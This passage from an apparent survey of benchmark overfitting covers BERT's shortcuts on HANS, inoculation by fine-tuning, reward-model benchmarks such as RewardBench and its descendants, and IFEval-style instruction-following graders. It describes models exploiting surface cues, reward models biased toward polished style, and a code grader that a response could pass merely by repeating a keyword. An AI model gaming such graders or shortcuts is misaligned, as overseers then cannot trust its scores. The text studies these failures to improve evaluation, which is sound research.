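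| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | BERT's accuracy, MultiNLI only | BERT's accuracy, with other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 100% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | No | 50% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Yes | 100% | 3% |
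| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100% | 0% |

The first row looks like a complete success. The second looks like one only when read without the third, because the same copy of BERT took the "unless" and "because" tests and answered "not entailed" almost every time. In the last two rows, each copy had trained on the passive template it wasn't tested on, and it gave that template's answer to every passive sentence.

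BERT's average accuracy on unseen templates rose from 12% to 56% for the 15 where the shortcut fails, but fell from 98% to 73% for the 15 where it works. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from answering "not entailed" more often. Over all 30 templates, accuracy rose only from 55% to 64%, compared with 100% for the copy that had trained on all of them. These figures are rough because each comes from a single training run, and BERT's scores on HANS vary between runs.

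McCoy and colleagues also tested the copy trained on all 30 templates on an outside dataset about comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. HANS has no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. On items where the shortcut fails, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The researchers suggest that HANS helped more with short sentences because most of its own are short. Accuracy stayed at 100% on items where the shortcut works, so a new bias toward "not entailed" can't explain the gain.

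### A few hundred swapped sentences

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, got better transfer from far less data, without using HANS's templates. They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis that 16 El Grecos contain the collection. They labelled these pairs as not entailed and added 101, 405 or 1,215 of them to MultiNLI's training set.

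This time, HANS's recipe was not used to make the training data. With the largest set, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on items where the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but is not entailed by it. (The figures for the short comparisons happen to be the same.) After training on just 405 examples, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS right. Its accuracy also rose on sentence types missing from the new training data, from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on some with relative clauses.

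The researchers argue that BERT had already learned a good deal about sentence structure from its general training, but that training on MultiNLI had done little to make it use this information. A few hundred examples were enough to change that. As a check, they also shuffled the words of MultiNLI sentences and gave them random labels, which didn't help.

Accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%, and accuracy fell on entailed items, where the shortcut had given the right answer. Still, this experiment is stronger evidence of transfer than the one with withheld templates, because it used 15 training runs for each set size and took its training and test sentences from different sources.

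### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on a challenge set could mean that a model is incapable of the task, or just that its training data lacked such cases. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Their method continues training the model on a small number of challenge examples, at most 1,000 in their experiments, then tests it again on both the challenge set and the original benchmark. They describe three outcomes:

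| Outcome | Challenge score | Original score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to about the original score | Holds | The original training data lacked such cases |
| 2 | Stays low | Holds | The model has a deeper weakness |
| 3 | May rise or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains misleading clues |

The experiments produced all three outcomes. One NLI challenge set added the words "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and training on 100 examples was enough for the ESIM model to recover more than 90% of its lost accuracy (outcome 1). Misspelled words remained a problem even after training (outcome 2). On a numerical reasoning set, 100 examples were enough to recover all the lost accuracy, but ESIM got worse at MultiNLI (outcome 3).

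ESIM can't have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. The researchers looked more closely at the numerical set and found that three rules correctly label 82% of its 7,596 items:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

None of these rules requires comparing two numbers. Liu and colleagues concluded that if a model easily masters a challenge set but gets worse at the original task, the set probably tests only a narrow part of the skill.

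The method shows whether a model can learn to pass a challenge set, but not whether it learned a skill or just a template, because the second test uses new items from the same recipe. In the "and true is true" set, for example, a model may have learned only to ignore those four words, which would work for this set but wouldn't necessarily help with other irrelevant text.

A model's score on the original benchmark doesn't reliably show whether it has learned the patterns of a challenge set. BiDAF lost less than a point on SQuAD when it learned AddSent's patterns, and BERT lost nothing on MultiNLI when it learned the HANS templates. Both were trained on the original and challenge data together, which probably kept their scores up. A habit such as ignoring the last sentence can also have little effect on the original score if that sentence rarely contains the answer.

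Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested this weakness directly in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They wrote templates for two kinds of inference and controlled how the training items differed from the test items. In one experiment, BERT had to make inferences about numbers, such as that "more than 7 years" implies "more than 2 years". It scored 40% before training on such items and seemed to have learned the task after 10,000 examples. This result implies, by the logic of inoculation, that MultiNLI had lacked such cases.

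The researchers then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, using the same sentence templates. Its accuracy on the new ranges stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving, while its accuracy on the training range was much higher. The researchers suggest that BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers. Its partial success on the new ranges may overstate what it learned about numbers, since it could rule out some labels from the phrases "more than" and "less than" alone.

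The second kind of inference was grammatical, as in recognizing that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". BERT generalized well to verbs it had not trained on, but less well from simple sentences to complex ones.

Five years later, some researchers were still training models on challenge sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses them as a "treatment tool" for question-answering models and discusses the concern that such training can overfit a model to clues specific to the challenge set.

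### When the gains transferred

The SQuAD and HANS experiments allow a direct comparison between gains on data made with the training recipe and gains on other data. The figures for HANS and the comparisons dataset weight entailed and non-entailed items equally.

| Training data | Gain on the same recipe | Held-out test | Gain on the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent distractors (BiDAF) | 35.6 | AddSentMod | 4.9 |
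| AddSent distractors (Wang and Bansal's model) | 37.1 | AddSentMod | 4.9 |
| HANS templates (BERT) | 45 | Withheld HANS templates | 9 |
| HANS templates (BERT) | 45 | Short comparisons | 22.5 |
| HANS templates (BERT) | 45 | Long comparisons | 3.5 |

Training on a recipe improved held-out results in every case, but by no more than half as much as it improved results on the recipe itself. The amount of training data doesn't explain why the held-out gains differ. Thousands of examples from 24 HANS templates raised accuracy on the other six by only 9 points on average, whereas a few hundred swapped sentences helped BERT with several kinds of sentence that weren't among them.

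The model's existing abilities mattered more. Min and colleagues could draw on BERT's knowledge of sentence structure, but the same kind of training can't help a model that lacks the ability to use it. One of the models McCoy and colleagues tested ignores word order. Even after training on all the HANS templates, it scored only 26% on the non-entailed items that test word overlap, such as subject-object swaps.

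Gains also carried over to later tests better when the training items varied in the same ways as the test items. Training with distractors in random positions protected Wang and Bansal's model when a test moved the distractor. Training BERT on numbers from 30 to 49, however, did not prepare it for numbers in the 60s.

The training data also has to include cases where the same surface pattern leads to different answers, as the passive sentences in HANS illustrate. BERT handled passives perfectly when it trained on examples with both answers, and failed completely on those with whichever answer was missing from training. Gururangan and colleagues had similarly suggested balancing clues such as the word "no" across SNLI's labels, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would only turn the word into a clue for the other two labels.

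## Reward-model benchmarks from LLMBar to RewardBench 2

If the more polished answer is always the wrong one, preference pairs can mislead a model as the passive sentences in HANS did. LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, includes many pairs where the more polished answer is wrong, to test whether a judge prefers an answer that follows the instruction to one that only reads better. Other researchers have since used one of LLMBar's methods, GPTInst, to make both training data and a newer benchmark. Their published results show much of what models gained from the method.

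### How GPTInst makes a pair

GPTInst alters an instruction slightly, has a strong model answer the altered version, and uses that fluent but off-topic answer as the rejected one. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, openly adapted the method to make training pairs. Their version has six steps:

1. Take an instruction from an existing dataset.
2. Ask GPT-4 for a related instruction whose correct answer would look right for the original but be wrong.
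3. Ask GPT-4 whether the two instructions ask the same thing, and drop the pair if they do.
4. Take the chosen answer, a correct response to the original instruction, from GPT-3.5 or from the source dataset.
5. Have GPT-4 answer the altered instruction, and use this as the rejected answer.
6. Show the pair to two weaker judge models, and drop it if both pick the right answer.

An invented pair might look like this:

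| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | List three ways to use up stale bread. |
| Altered instruction (not shown to the reward model) | List three ways to stop bread from going stale. |
| Chosen answer | Make croutons, breadcrumbs or bread pudding. |
| Rejected answer | 1. Slice the loaf and freeze it, which almost stops the staling process. 2. Store it in a bread box and not in the fridge. 3. Buy whole loaves and cut them only as needed. |

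The rejected answer is good advice on a different question. A reward model can get this pair right by comparing each answer with the instruction, or just by giving lower scores to the detailed, numbered answers GPT-4 tends to write. Training on such pairs reinforces both approaches equally.

The off-topic method produced 3,062 of the 8,504 pairs in the OffsetBias dataset. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate error, such as the claim that the kookaburra is native to Korea. GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote every rejected answer, while the chosen answers came from GPT-3.5 or the source datasets. A reward model could therefore get nearly every pair right by detecting the style of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, without using the instruction.

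Park and colleagues designed OffsetBias this way to cancel a bias in judges trained on the preference data of the time. In most of that data, GPT-4 had written the *chosen* answers, and the judges overrated answers that resembled GPT-4's, especially long ones. The paper warns that the dataset introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommends it only as a supplement to other data.

To see why the size of the correction matters, suppose a reward model scores each answer as its quality plus b times its polish. In the bread pair, the chosen answer is 1 point better in quality and the rejected answer is 1 point more polished. In a second pair, the chosen answer is 1 point better on both.

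| Value of b | Margin on the bread pair (1 − b) | Margin on the second pair (1 + b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (favours polish) | −1, wrong | 3, right |
| 0 (ignores polish) | 1, right | 1, right |
| −2 (penalises polish) | 3, right | −1, wrong |

If the polished answer is worse in every pair, a benchmark can't distinguish a reward model that has lost its bias toward polish from one that has become biased against it. Distinguishing them requires pairs in which the polished answer is better.

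### LLMBar inside RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) presents RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in four main sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. In Chat, the better answer usually comes from the stronger model, as when GPT-4 Turbo is paired with the much weaker Alpaca 7B. Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 419 come from LLMBar, including 92 made with GPTInst.

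Later papers usually report the plain average of the four sections, which gives LLMBar's pairs about 23% of the score, although they are 14% of the items.

Chat Hard also left the most room for improvement. Among the 20 leading open models in the paper by Lambert and colleagues, most scored above 90% on Chat, but their Chat Hard scores ranged from 47.1% to 76.8%. Guessing would give 50%. A developer who wanted a higher leaderboard rank therefore had good reason to look for training data that helped on items like LLMBar's.

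### What the OffsetBias pairs taught

Park and colleagues trained two judges from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each of which reads two answers and picks one. They trained the first on about 268,000 existing preference examples and the second on the same examples plus OffsetBias. The table shows their accuracy on each part of LLMBar.

| Part of LLMBar | Source of the rejected answer | Pairs | Without OffsetBias | With OffsetBias |
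|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Existing preference data | 100 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| Neighbor | An answer to a similar instruction | 134 | 64.2 | 81.0 |
| GPTInst | An answer to an instruction altered by GPT-4 | 92 | 73.4 | 91.8 |
| GPTOut | A deliberately unhelpful answer by GPT-4 | 47 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Manual | Curated by hand | 46 | 57.6 | 71.7 |

Accuracy rose most on GPTInst, the method Park and colleagues had adapted, and almost as much on Neighbor, where the rejected answers also respond to the wrong instruction. The 14-point gain on the hand-curated pairs suggests that the judge learned more than patterns typical of GPT-4's output, though 46 pairs are too few to be sure. Accuracy on GPTOut barely changed, which is surprising because the prompts for the planted-error pairs in OffsetBias, like those for GPTOut, asked for an answer that looked right but was unhelpful.

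Park and colleagues trained more judges with one kind of pair left out, to separate the effects of the two methods. The first row below is calculated from their scores on the individual subsets and is not in their table. HHH tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench compares chatbots' answers to general questions.

| Added to the existing preference data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
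|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.1 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Planted-error pairs only | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| Off-topic pairs only | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| Both | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |

Leaving out the off-topic pairs lowered accuracy on LLMBar from 81.4% to 67.2% and hardly changed it on HHH or MT-Bench. Park and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between their method and GPTInst. Used alone, the planted-error pairs added about 4 points on both HHH and MT-Bench and nothing on LLMBar.

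So the off-topic pairs helped almost only on the benchmark whose recipe they copied. That looks like recipe overfitting, but HHH and MT-Bench are poor held-out tests of whether a judge can spot off-topic answers, because they may contain few of them. If so, even a judge that had really learned the skill would gain little on these benchmarks. A better test would collect cases where a chatbot misread a real user's request.

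### One reward model before and after

Park and colleagues also trained a model on OffsetBias and some of the original training data for FsfairX, an existing reward model, then merged it with FsfairX by averaging their weights. The score on Chat Hard rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, about 71 more correct pairs, and the score on Chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%, about 8 fewer.

The Chat score fell only slightly, which is evidence that the reward model did not simply learn to reject polished answers. A model that did would have done terribly on pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's answer beats Alpaca's. But a milder bias against polish might not show up on these pairs, because the two models differ so much in quality.

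Other benchmarks give a fuller picture. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ran a large group of reward models, including FsfairX and the OffsetBias model, on seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What decides the right answer | FsfairX | OffsetBias model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly construction of the pair, with human checks | 84.7 | 89.0 | +4.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly correctness or following the prompt | 62.9 | 64.8 | +1.9 |
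| JudgeBench | Correctness | 59.9 | 63.5 | +3.6 |
| PPE Correctness | Correctness | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.0 |
| RM-Bench | Small planted errors, with style varied | 70.5 | 71.3 | +0.8 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by users | 63.1 | 59.2 | −3.9 |
| RMB | Ratings by GPT-4 | 70.2 | 57.8 | −12.4 |

The OffsetBias model was better at picking correct answers and worse at predicting which answers people or GPT-4 would prefer. One would expect this if the model had learned to penalize GPT-4's style, which many users like and GPT-4 probably rates highly too.

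The gains on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness suggest that some of the improvement on RewardBench was real, since neither benchmark uses LLMBar's method. But someone who looked only at RewardBench would see a gain of 4.3 points and miss the loss of 12.4 points on RMB. The average over all seven benchmarks fell slightly, from 67.5 to 67.1. The merging may have caused some of these changes, and Park and colleagues did not report results for a merged model without OffsetBias.

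### Skywork-Reward and Chat Hard

Skywork AI then included all 8,504 OffsetBias pairs in its 2024 training set, where they made up about a tenth of the data. Its reward models did much better on Chat Hard than models that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base models on Preference 700K, an older and much larger collection:

| Base model | Training data | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
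| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference 700K | 98.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork 80K | 95.8 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Preference 700K | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Skywork 80K | 95.8 | 91.4 |

The 27-billion-parameter model scored 91.4% on Chat Hard, which made it the only model above 90%. As with OffsetBias alone, the Chat Hard score rose a lot and the Chat score fell by about 2 points.

Copied prompts are unlikely to explain gains of 20 points, since Chat Hard scores changed by no more than 1.5 points when Skywork removed the Magpie Ultra prompts that overlapped with RewardBench.

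It is harder to say how much of the gain came from OffsetBias, because the two training sets have little in common and the paper doesn't report results for Skywork's data without OffsetBias. Before filtering, only about 2% of Skywork's 378,000 pairs came from OffsetBias, and the Gemma model trained on the full collection scored 87.5% on Chat Hard. Filtering raised both the share of OffsetBias pairs and the score, but it also removed a lot of poor data.

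Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had already come close without this recipe, scoring 87.1% on Chat Hard. Liu and colleagues partly credit HelpSteer2, a small dataset with human ratings, for that score. The score shows that a model can do well on Chat Hard without OffsetBias, but because Nemotron is about twelve times the size of Skywork's larger model, it doesn't show that Skywork's models would have done so.

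### A test with 12,190 votes

A reward model's main job is to help train other models, so the most relevant test is whether it makes them better. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran this test for nine popular reward models while developing PPE, the source of two benchmarks in the comparison of FsfairX and OffsetBias. For each reward model, they:

1. Collected 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots.
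2. Had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each prompt.
3. Used the reward model's top-scoring answer as the chosen one and a randomly selected lower-ranked answer as the rejected one.
4. Trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

All nine training runs used the same prompts, candidate answers and training method, so only the reward model differed. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the nine trained models, the untrained one and two other Llama models, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

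| Reward model used for training | Difference from the untrained model | Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias | +22 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM | +11 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (untrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 0 | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork 8B | −2 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
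| Skywork 27B | −5 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The chatbot trained with Skywork's 27B model, the leader on RewardBench, scored 5 points below the untrained one. The intervals overlap, so the training may have had no effect. The chatbot trained with the OffsetBias model scored 22 points above the untrained one, and those intervals don't overlap. On the usual scale for Arena scores, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, which is a modest improvement.

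The OffsetBias result is evidence that reward models trained on LLMBar's recipe can learn something useful, although the Skywork result alone would be consistent with their learning only a trick for Chat Hard. Park and colleagues had applied the recipe more directly than anyone, and their reward model still made a chatbot that people preferred. All 16 candidate answers came from the same Llama model, so a reward model that had learned only the most obvious shortcut, rejecting GPT-4's writing, would have had little basis for choosing among them.

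The amount of OffsetBias data also can't explain why one model helped and the other didn't, because OffsetBias pairs made up about a tenth of the new training data in both cases. InternLM2-20B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, whose developers trained them on very different data, did as badly as Skywork's models.

The vote does not prove that the OffsetBias pairs themselves helped, because none of the nine chatbots was trained with the original FsfairX. The closest substitute is ArmoRM, which builds on FsfairX without OffsetBias. The chatbot trained with ArmoRM scored 1189, with an interval that overlaps that of the chatbot trained with the OffsetBias model. Training on the recipe probably did not ruin the reward model.

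Frick and colleagues also found that, among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse chatbots. This evidence is fragile because the researchers had deliberately picked models that did well on RewardBench, and a correlation over nine models with similar scores can easily change sign. They also caution that their results apply to one base model and one training method, and that other methods may give reward models more chances to go wrong.

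### When RewardBench scores stopped carrying over

Liu and colleagues compared many more models in the second Skywork paper, though they used other benchmarks in place of human votes. They plotted the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models against the models' average scores on newer benchmarks. Over the whole range, models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to score higher on the newer benchmarks. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

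Their full results show how flat the relationship was. The last column below averages the five benchmarks that come from outside the RewardBench series.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9 | 62.8 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 84.7 | 65.0 |
| OffsetBias (8B) | 89.0 | 63.2 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 90.4 | 62.9 |
| Skywork 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 63.8 |
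| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 95.1 | 68.9 |

From the first row to the fifth, the RewardBench score rises by 12 points, while the average score on the other benchmarks rises by 1. The last two models do better, but they are much larger. In an extreme case, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4% on RewardBench and 52.3% on PPE Preference, where guessing would give about 50%.

Some of this flattening could happen without overfitting. RewardBench tests only some of what the other benchmarks test, and a model can't gain much on a section where it already scores 97%. Recipe overfitting on Chat Hard would also produce this pattern, and these averages can't show how much each cause contributed.

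Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on the leaderboard used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. The shared material came largely from Skywork's first release, which other developers had built on since September 2024. If models could learn a shortcut from that data, many of the leading ones may have learned it. Their high scores on Chat Hard were therefore much weaker evidence than the same scores from independently developed models would have been.

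Skywork's second series did not follow this pattern, at least on benchmarks. The strongest model in its main release, with 8 billion parameters, scored 96.4% on RewardBench and averaged 85.8% over all seven benchmarks, 12 points above INF-ORM. The developers started from the cleaned version of their first dataset, which still contained OffsetBias, and expanded it to 26 million pairs with help from human annotators and language models. They removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. This search would miss new pairs made with a benchmark's recipe. All the pairs came from public preference data, mostly from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face, so finding such pairs would require checking how each source was made.

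### RewardBench 2 and its Focus section

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt RewardBench with harder items. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people asked a chatbot. In most sections, the reward model has to score the right answer above three others, so guessing gives 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

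The new prompts protect against item contamination, but the Focus section, which replaces Chat Hard, keeps LLMBar's method. For each of its 495 prompts, a language model rewrote the prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten versions became the three rejected answers. One prompt is about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, its effects on the environment, and changes in American public opinion.

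Compared with OffsetBias, Focus changes three parts of the recipe and keeps one:

| Part of the recipe | OffsetBias, off-topic pairs | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt source | Public instruction datasets | Unreleased questions from users |
| Generator of rejected answers | GPT-4 | A pool of eight models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-4o |
| Format | One chosen answer, one rejected | One chosen answer, three rejected |
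| Source of the error | Answers to a slightly altered instruction | Answers to a slightly altered prompt |

Focus is therefore a reasonable held-out test for GPT-4's style, but it can't show whether a reward model is good only at spotting answers to rewritten prompts. A model that learned to spot these answers from OffsetBias should do well on Focus, even if it is no better at noticing other kinds of irrelevant answer.

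Models descended from Skywork's data score high on Focus. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model scores 98.4% on Focus and 77.6% on Math, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 80.5% and 89.8%. Even the smallest Skywork-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 79.4% on Focus, almost as high as Gemini.

This comparison is suggestive but not controlled. Gemini is a general-purpose model acting as a judge, while Skywork's models were built only to score answers. They also differ in size, training data and method, and Gemini is very good at mathematics. LMUnit, another specialised judge with 72 billion parameters, has a similar profile to Skywork's model, scoring 96.8% on Focus and 72.7% on Math. Many kinds of specialised training might produce this pattern.

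### The same base models with different data

Malik and colleagues also ran a better comparison, in which they trained reward models from the same base models on either Skywork's first dataset, with about 80,000 pairs, or the 270,000 pairs used to train the open model Tülu 3. Each cell below gives the score with Tülu's data, then the score with Skywork's.

| Base model | Focus | Math | Factuality |
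|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B SFT | 71.3 → 93.7 | 62.3 → 60.7 | 74.3 → 62.9 |
| Tülu 8B DPO | 72.3 → 89.3 | 63.4 → 57.9 | 72.6 → 63.2 |
| Tülu 8B RL | 72.5 → 86.3 | 61.7 → 57.9 | 72.4 → 60.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 76.0 → 83.4 | 64.5 → 71.6 | 69.1 → 60.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 76.2 → 92.3 | 63.9 → 66.7 | 75.4 → 62.5 |

For all five base models, Skywork's data gave a higher score on Focus, by 15 points on average, and a lower score on Factuality, by 11 points on average. Math scores rose for some models and fell for others. Skywork's data raised the overall score by an average of 2.4 points. Focus counts for a sixth of that score, so its gain alone added about 2.6 points, and without it Skywork's data would have had no overall advantage.

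These results show that the Focus gain comes from the data rather than from a general improvement. OffsetBias may not have caused it, though, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. Training on Skywork's data with the OffsetBias pairs removed, and again with only the off-topic pairs removed, would settle the question with fairly little compute.

The loss on Factuality is harder to interpret but may also involve planted errors. Malik and colleagues made some of this section's wrong answers by telling a model to add subtle mistakes, and took others from models' ordinary errors. The ordinary errors were harder for reward models to detect. Training on planted errors, as in most of OffsetBias, may therefore teach a reward model less about the mistakes that models make without being told to.

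Malik and colleagues also tested many of their reward models in practice. The first test was *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Tülu 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In the second test, they trained Tülu 8B SFT by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward. The table compares two reward models with the same base model, learning rate and number of passes through the data.

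| | Trained on Tülu's data | Trained on Skywork's data |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| Best of 16 answers | 53.6 | 49.2 |
| After reinforcement learning (54.1 before) | 59.5 | 58.5 |

The model trained on Skywork's data scored higher on both versions of RewardBench but did worse in both practical tests. Malik and colleagues attribute its weaker result in reinforcement learning to a mismatch between Skywork's prompts and those used in that training. The practical tests also favoured Tülu's data, which included answers from the same Tülu model whose output the reward models then had to judge.

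RewardBench 2's average score still predicted performance well, with a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling results across 113 reward models. The correlation for Focus was lower than for most other sections. Malik and colleagues suggest that none of the seven benchmarks directly tests the skill Focus measures, so its weak correlation doesn't make it useless. Focus could be the most relevant section for a developer whose users often get fluent answers to the wrong question.

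Malik and colleagues also saw signs that developers had been optimizing for the first RewardBench. Scores on the two versions were correlated among reward models the team had trained itself. The correlation was weaker among models from other developers, which the team describes as "a potential of metric capture to version 1". Outside models also vary more in size and design, which could weaken the correlation too.

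## Instruction-following and agent benchmarks whose recipes produce training data

Reusing LLMBar's method required a strong language model to write the misleading answers and a series of filters to check them. Recipes that use a short program as the grader are much easier to reuse. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such benchmark, IFEval, because human raters are slow and expensive and language-model judges can be biased. IFEval has 25 templates for constraints that code can check, such as a minimum number of words or a keyword that must appear several times, and about 500 prompts, each with one or more of these constraints.

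An invented item in this style reads, "Write an advert for a bakery. Use the word 'fresh' at least 3 times." A program counts how many times the word appears and returns a pass or a fail. It needs no reference answer, so it works on any response to any prompt. A developer can add the same constraint to thousands of other prompts and reward a model for each response that passes. Because the program checks nothing else, a response that only repeats "fresh" three times would also pass.

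### From IFEval's templates to training data

Nvidia built training data from IFEval's templates for Nemotron-4 340B, a large open model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Take a random prompt written by a language model, such as a request for an essay about machine learning.
2. Fill in one of IFEval's templates to get a constraint, such as "Your response should have three paragraphs."
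3. Join the prompt and the constraint.
4. Have several versions of the model answer.
5. Check the answers with a Python program. Use one that passes as the chosen answer and one that fails as the rejected answer.

Nvidia also wrote versions that applied the constraint to the rest of a conversation or asked the model to revise its previous answer. No step copies an IFEval prompt. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024), which also trains models on instructions that code can check, reports that an n-gram search found no overlap with IFEval, "thus eliminating any contamination concerns", but such a search cannot detect recipe overfitting.

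*Tulu 3* (2024) tested for overfitting directly by reserving some benchmarks for its finished models. One of these, IFEval-OOD, works like IFEval but has different constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 27.8% on IFEval-OOD. The paper concludes that models "generally overfit to IFEval". The gap suggests overfitting, but the new constraints may also have been harder.

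### Separate constraints for testing and training

Several of the same researchers then introduced IFBench, a more thorough held-out test with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). The underlying requests are unreleased messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some constraints came from chatbot users, and the researchers wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. One constraint requires a response to contain two statements for every question.

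IFTrain is a set of 29 additional constraints written for training and published with their checking programs. Developers can therefore get this kind of data without using the test constraints, although those are also public and nothing prevents a developer from training on them.

Pyatkin and colleagues used both sets to study which training data helps on which test. In most of these experiments, they took a version of Tülu 3 8B already trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and trained it further by reinforcement learning, using the checking programs as the reward.

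In one experiment, every training run used all of IFTrain plus 5 to 25 of IFEval's constraints. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on the number of IFEval constraints used.

Another experiment changed only the numbers in the templates. For example, when a template limited the number of sentences, the training prompts used values from 20 to 40 and the test prompts used values from 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range, much as BERT had performed poorly on numbers outside its training range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

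Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints improved results on both benchmarks, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The IFEval score fell most when training left out all the length constraints or all the keyword constraints, but stayed at about 90% when it left out either the letter-case or the format constraints.

### One result on three scales

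For the main result, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu DPO model on IFTrain and IFEval's constraints together. Whether the outcome looks like overfitting depends on how one measures the gain:

| | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| After training | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Share of errors removed | 59% | 26% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.0 | 0.9 |

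How well the training appears to transfer depends on how the gains are measured. In percentage points, the model gained more on IFBench, whose constraints were held out, than on IFEval, whose constraints it had practised, which looks like excellent transfer. But training removed 59% of its errors on IFEval and only 26% on IFBench, which looks like heavy overfitting. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p, the two gains are about equal.

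Measuring improvement in percentage points favours IFBench, because the model could gain at most 18.9 points on IFEval. Measuring the share of errors removed favours IFEval, where halving the errors takes a gain of about 9 points, compared with 37 on IFBench. Log-odds are better justified. If a model passes an item with probability σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the logistic function that reward models also use, then training that raises ability by a fixed amount raises the log-odds on every item by that amount, however hard the item.

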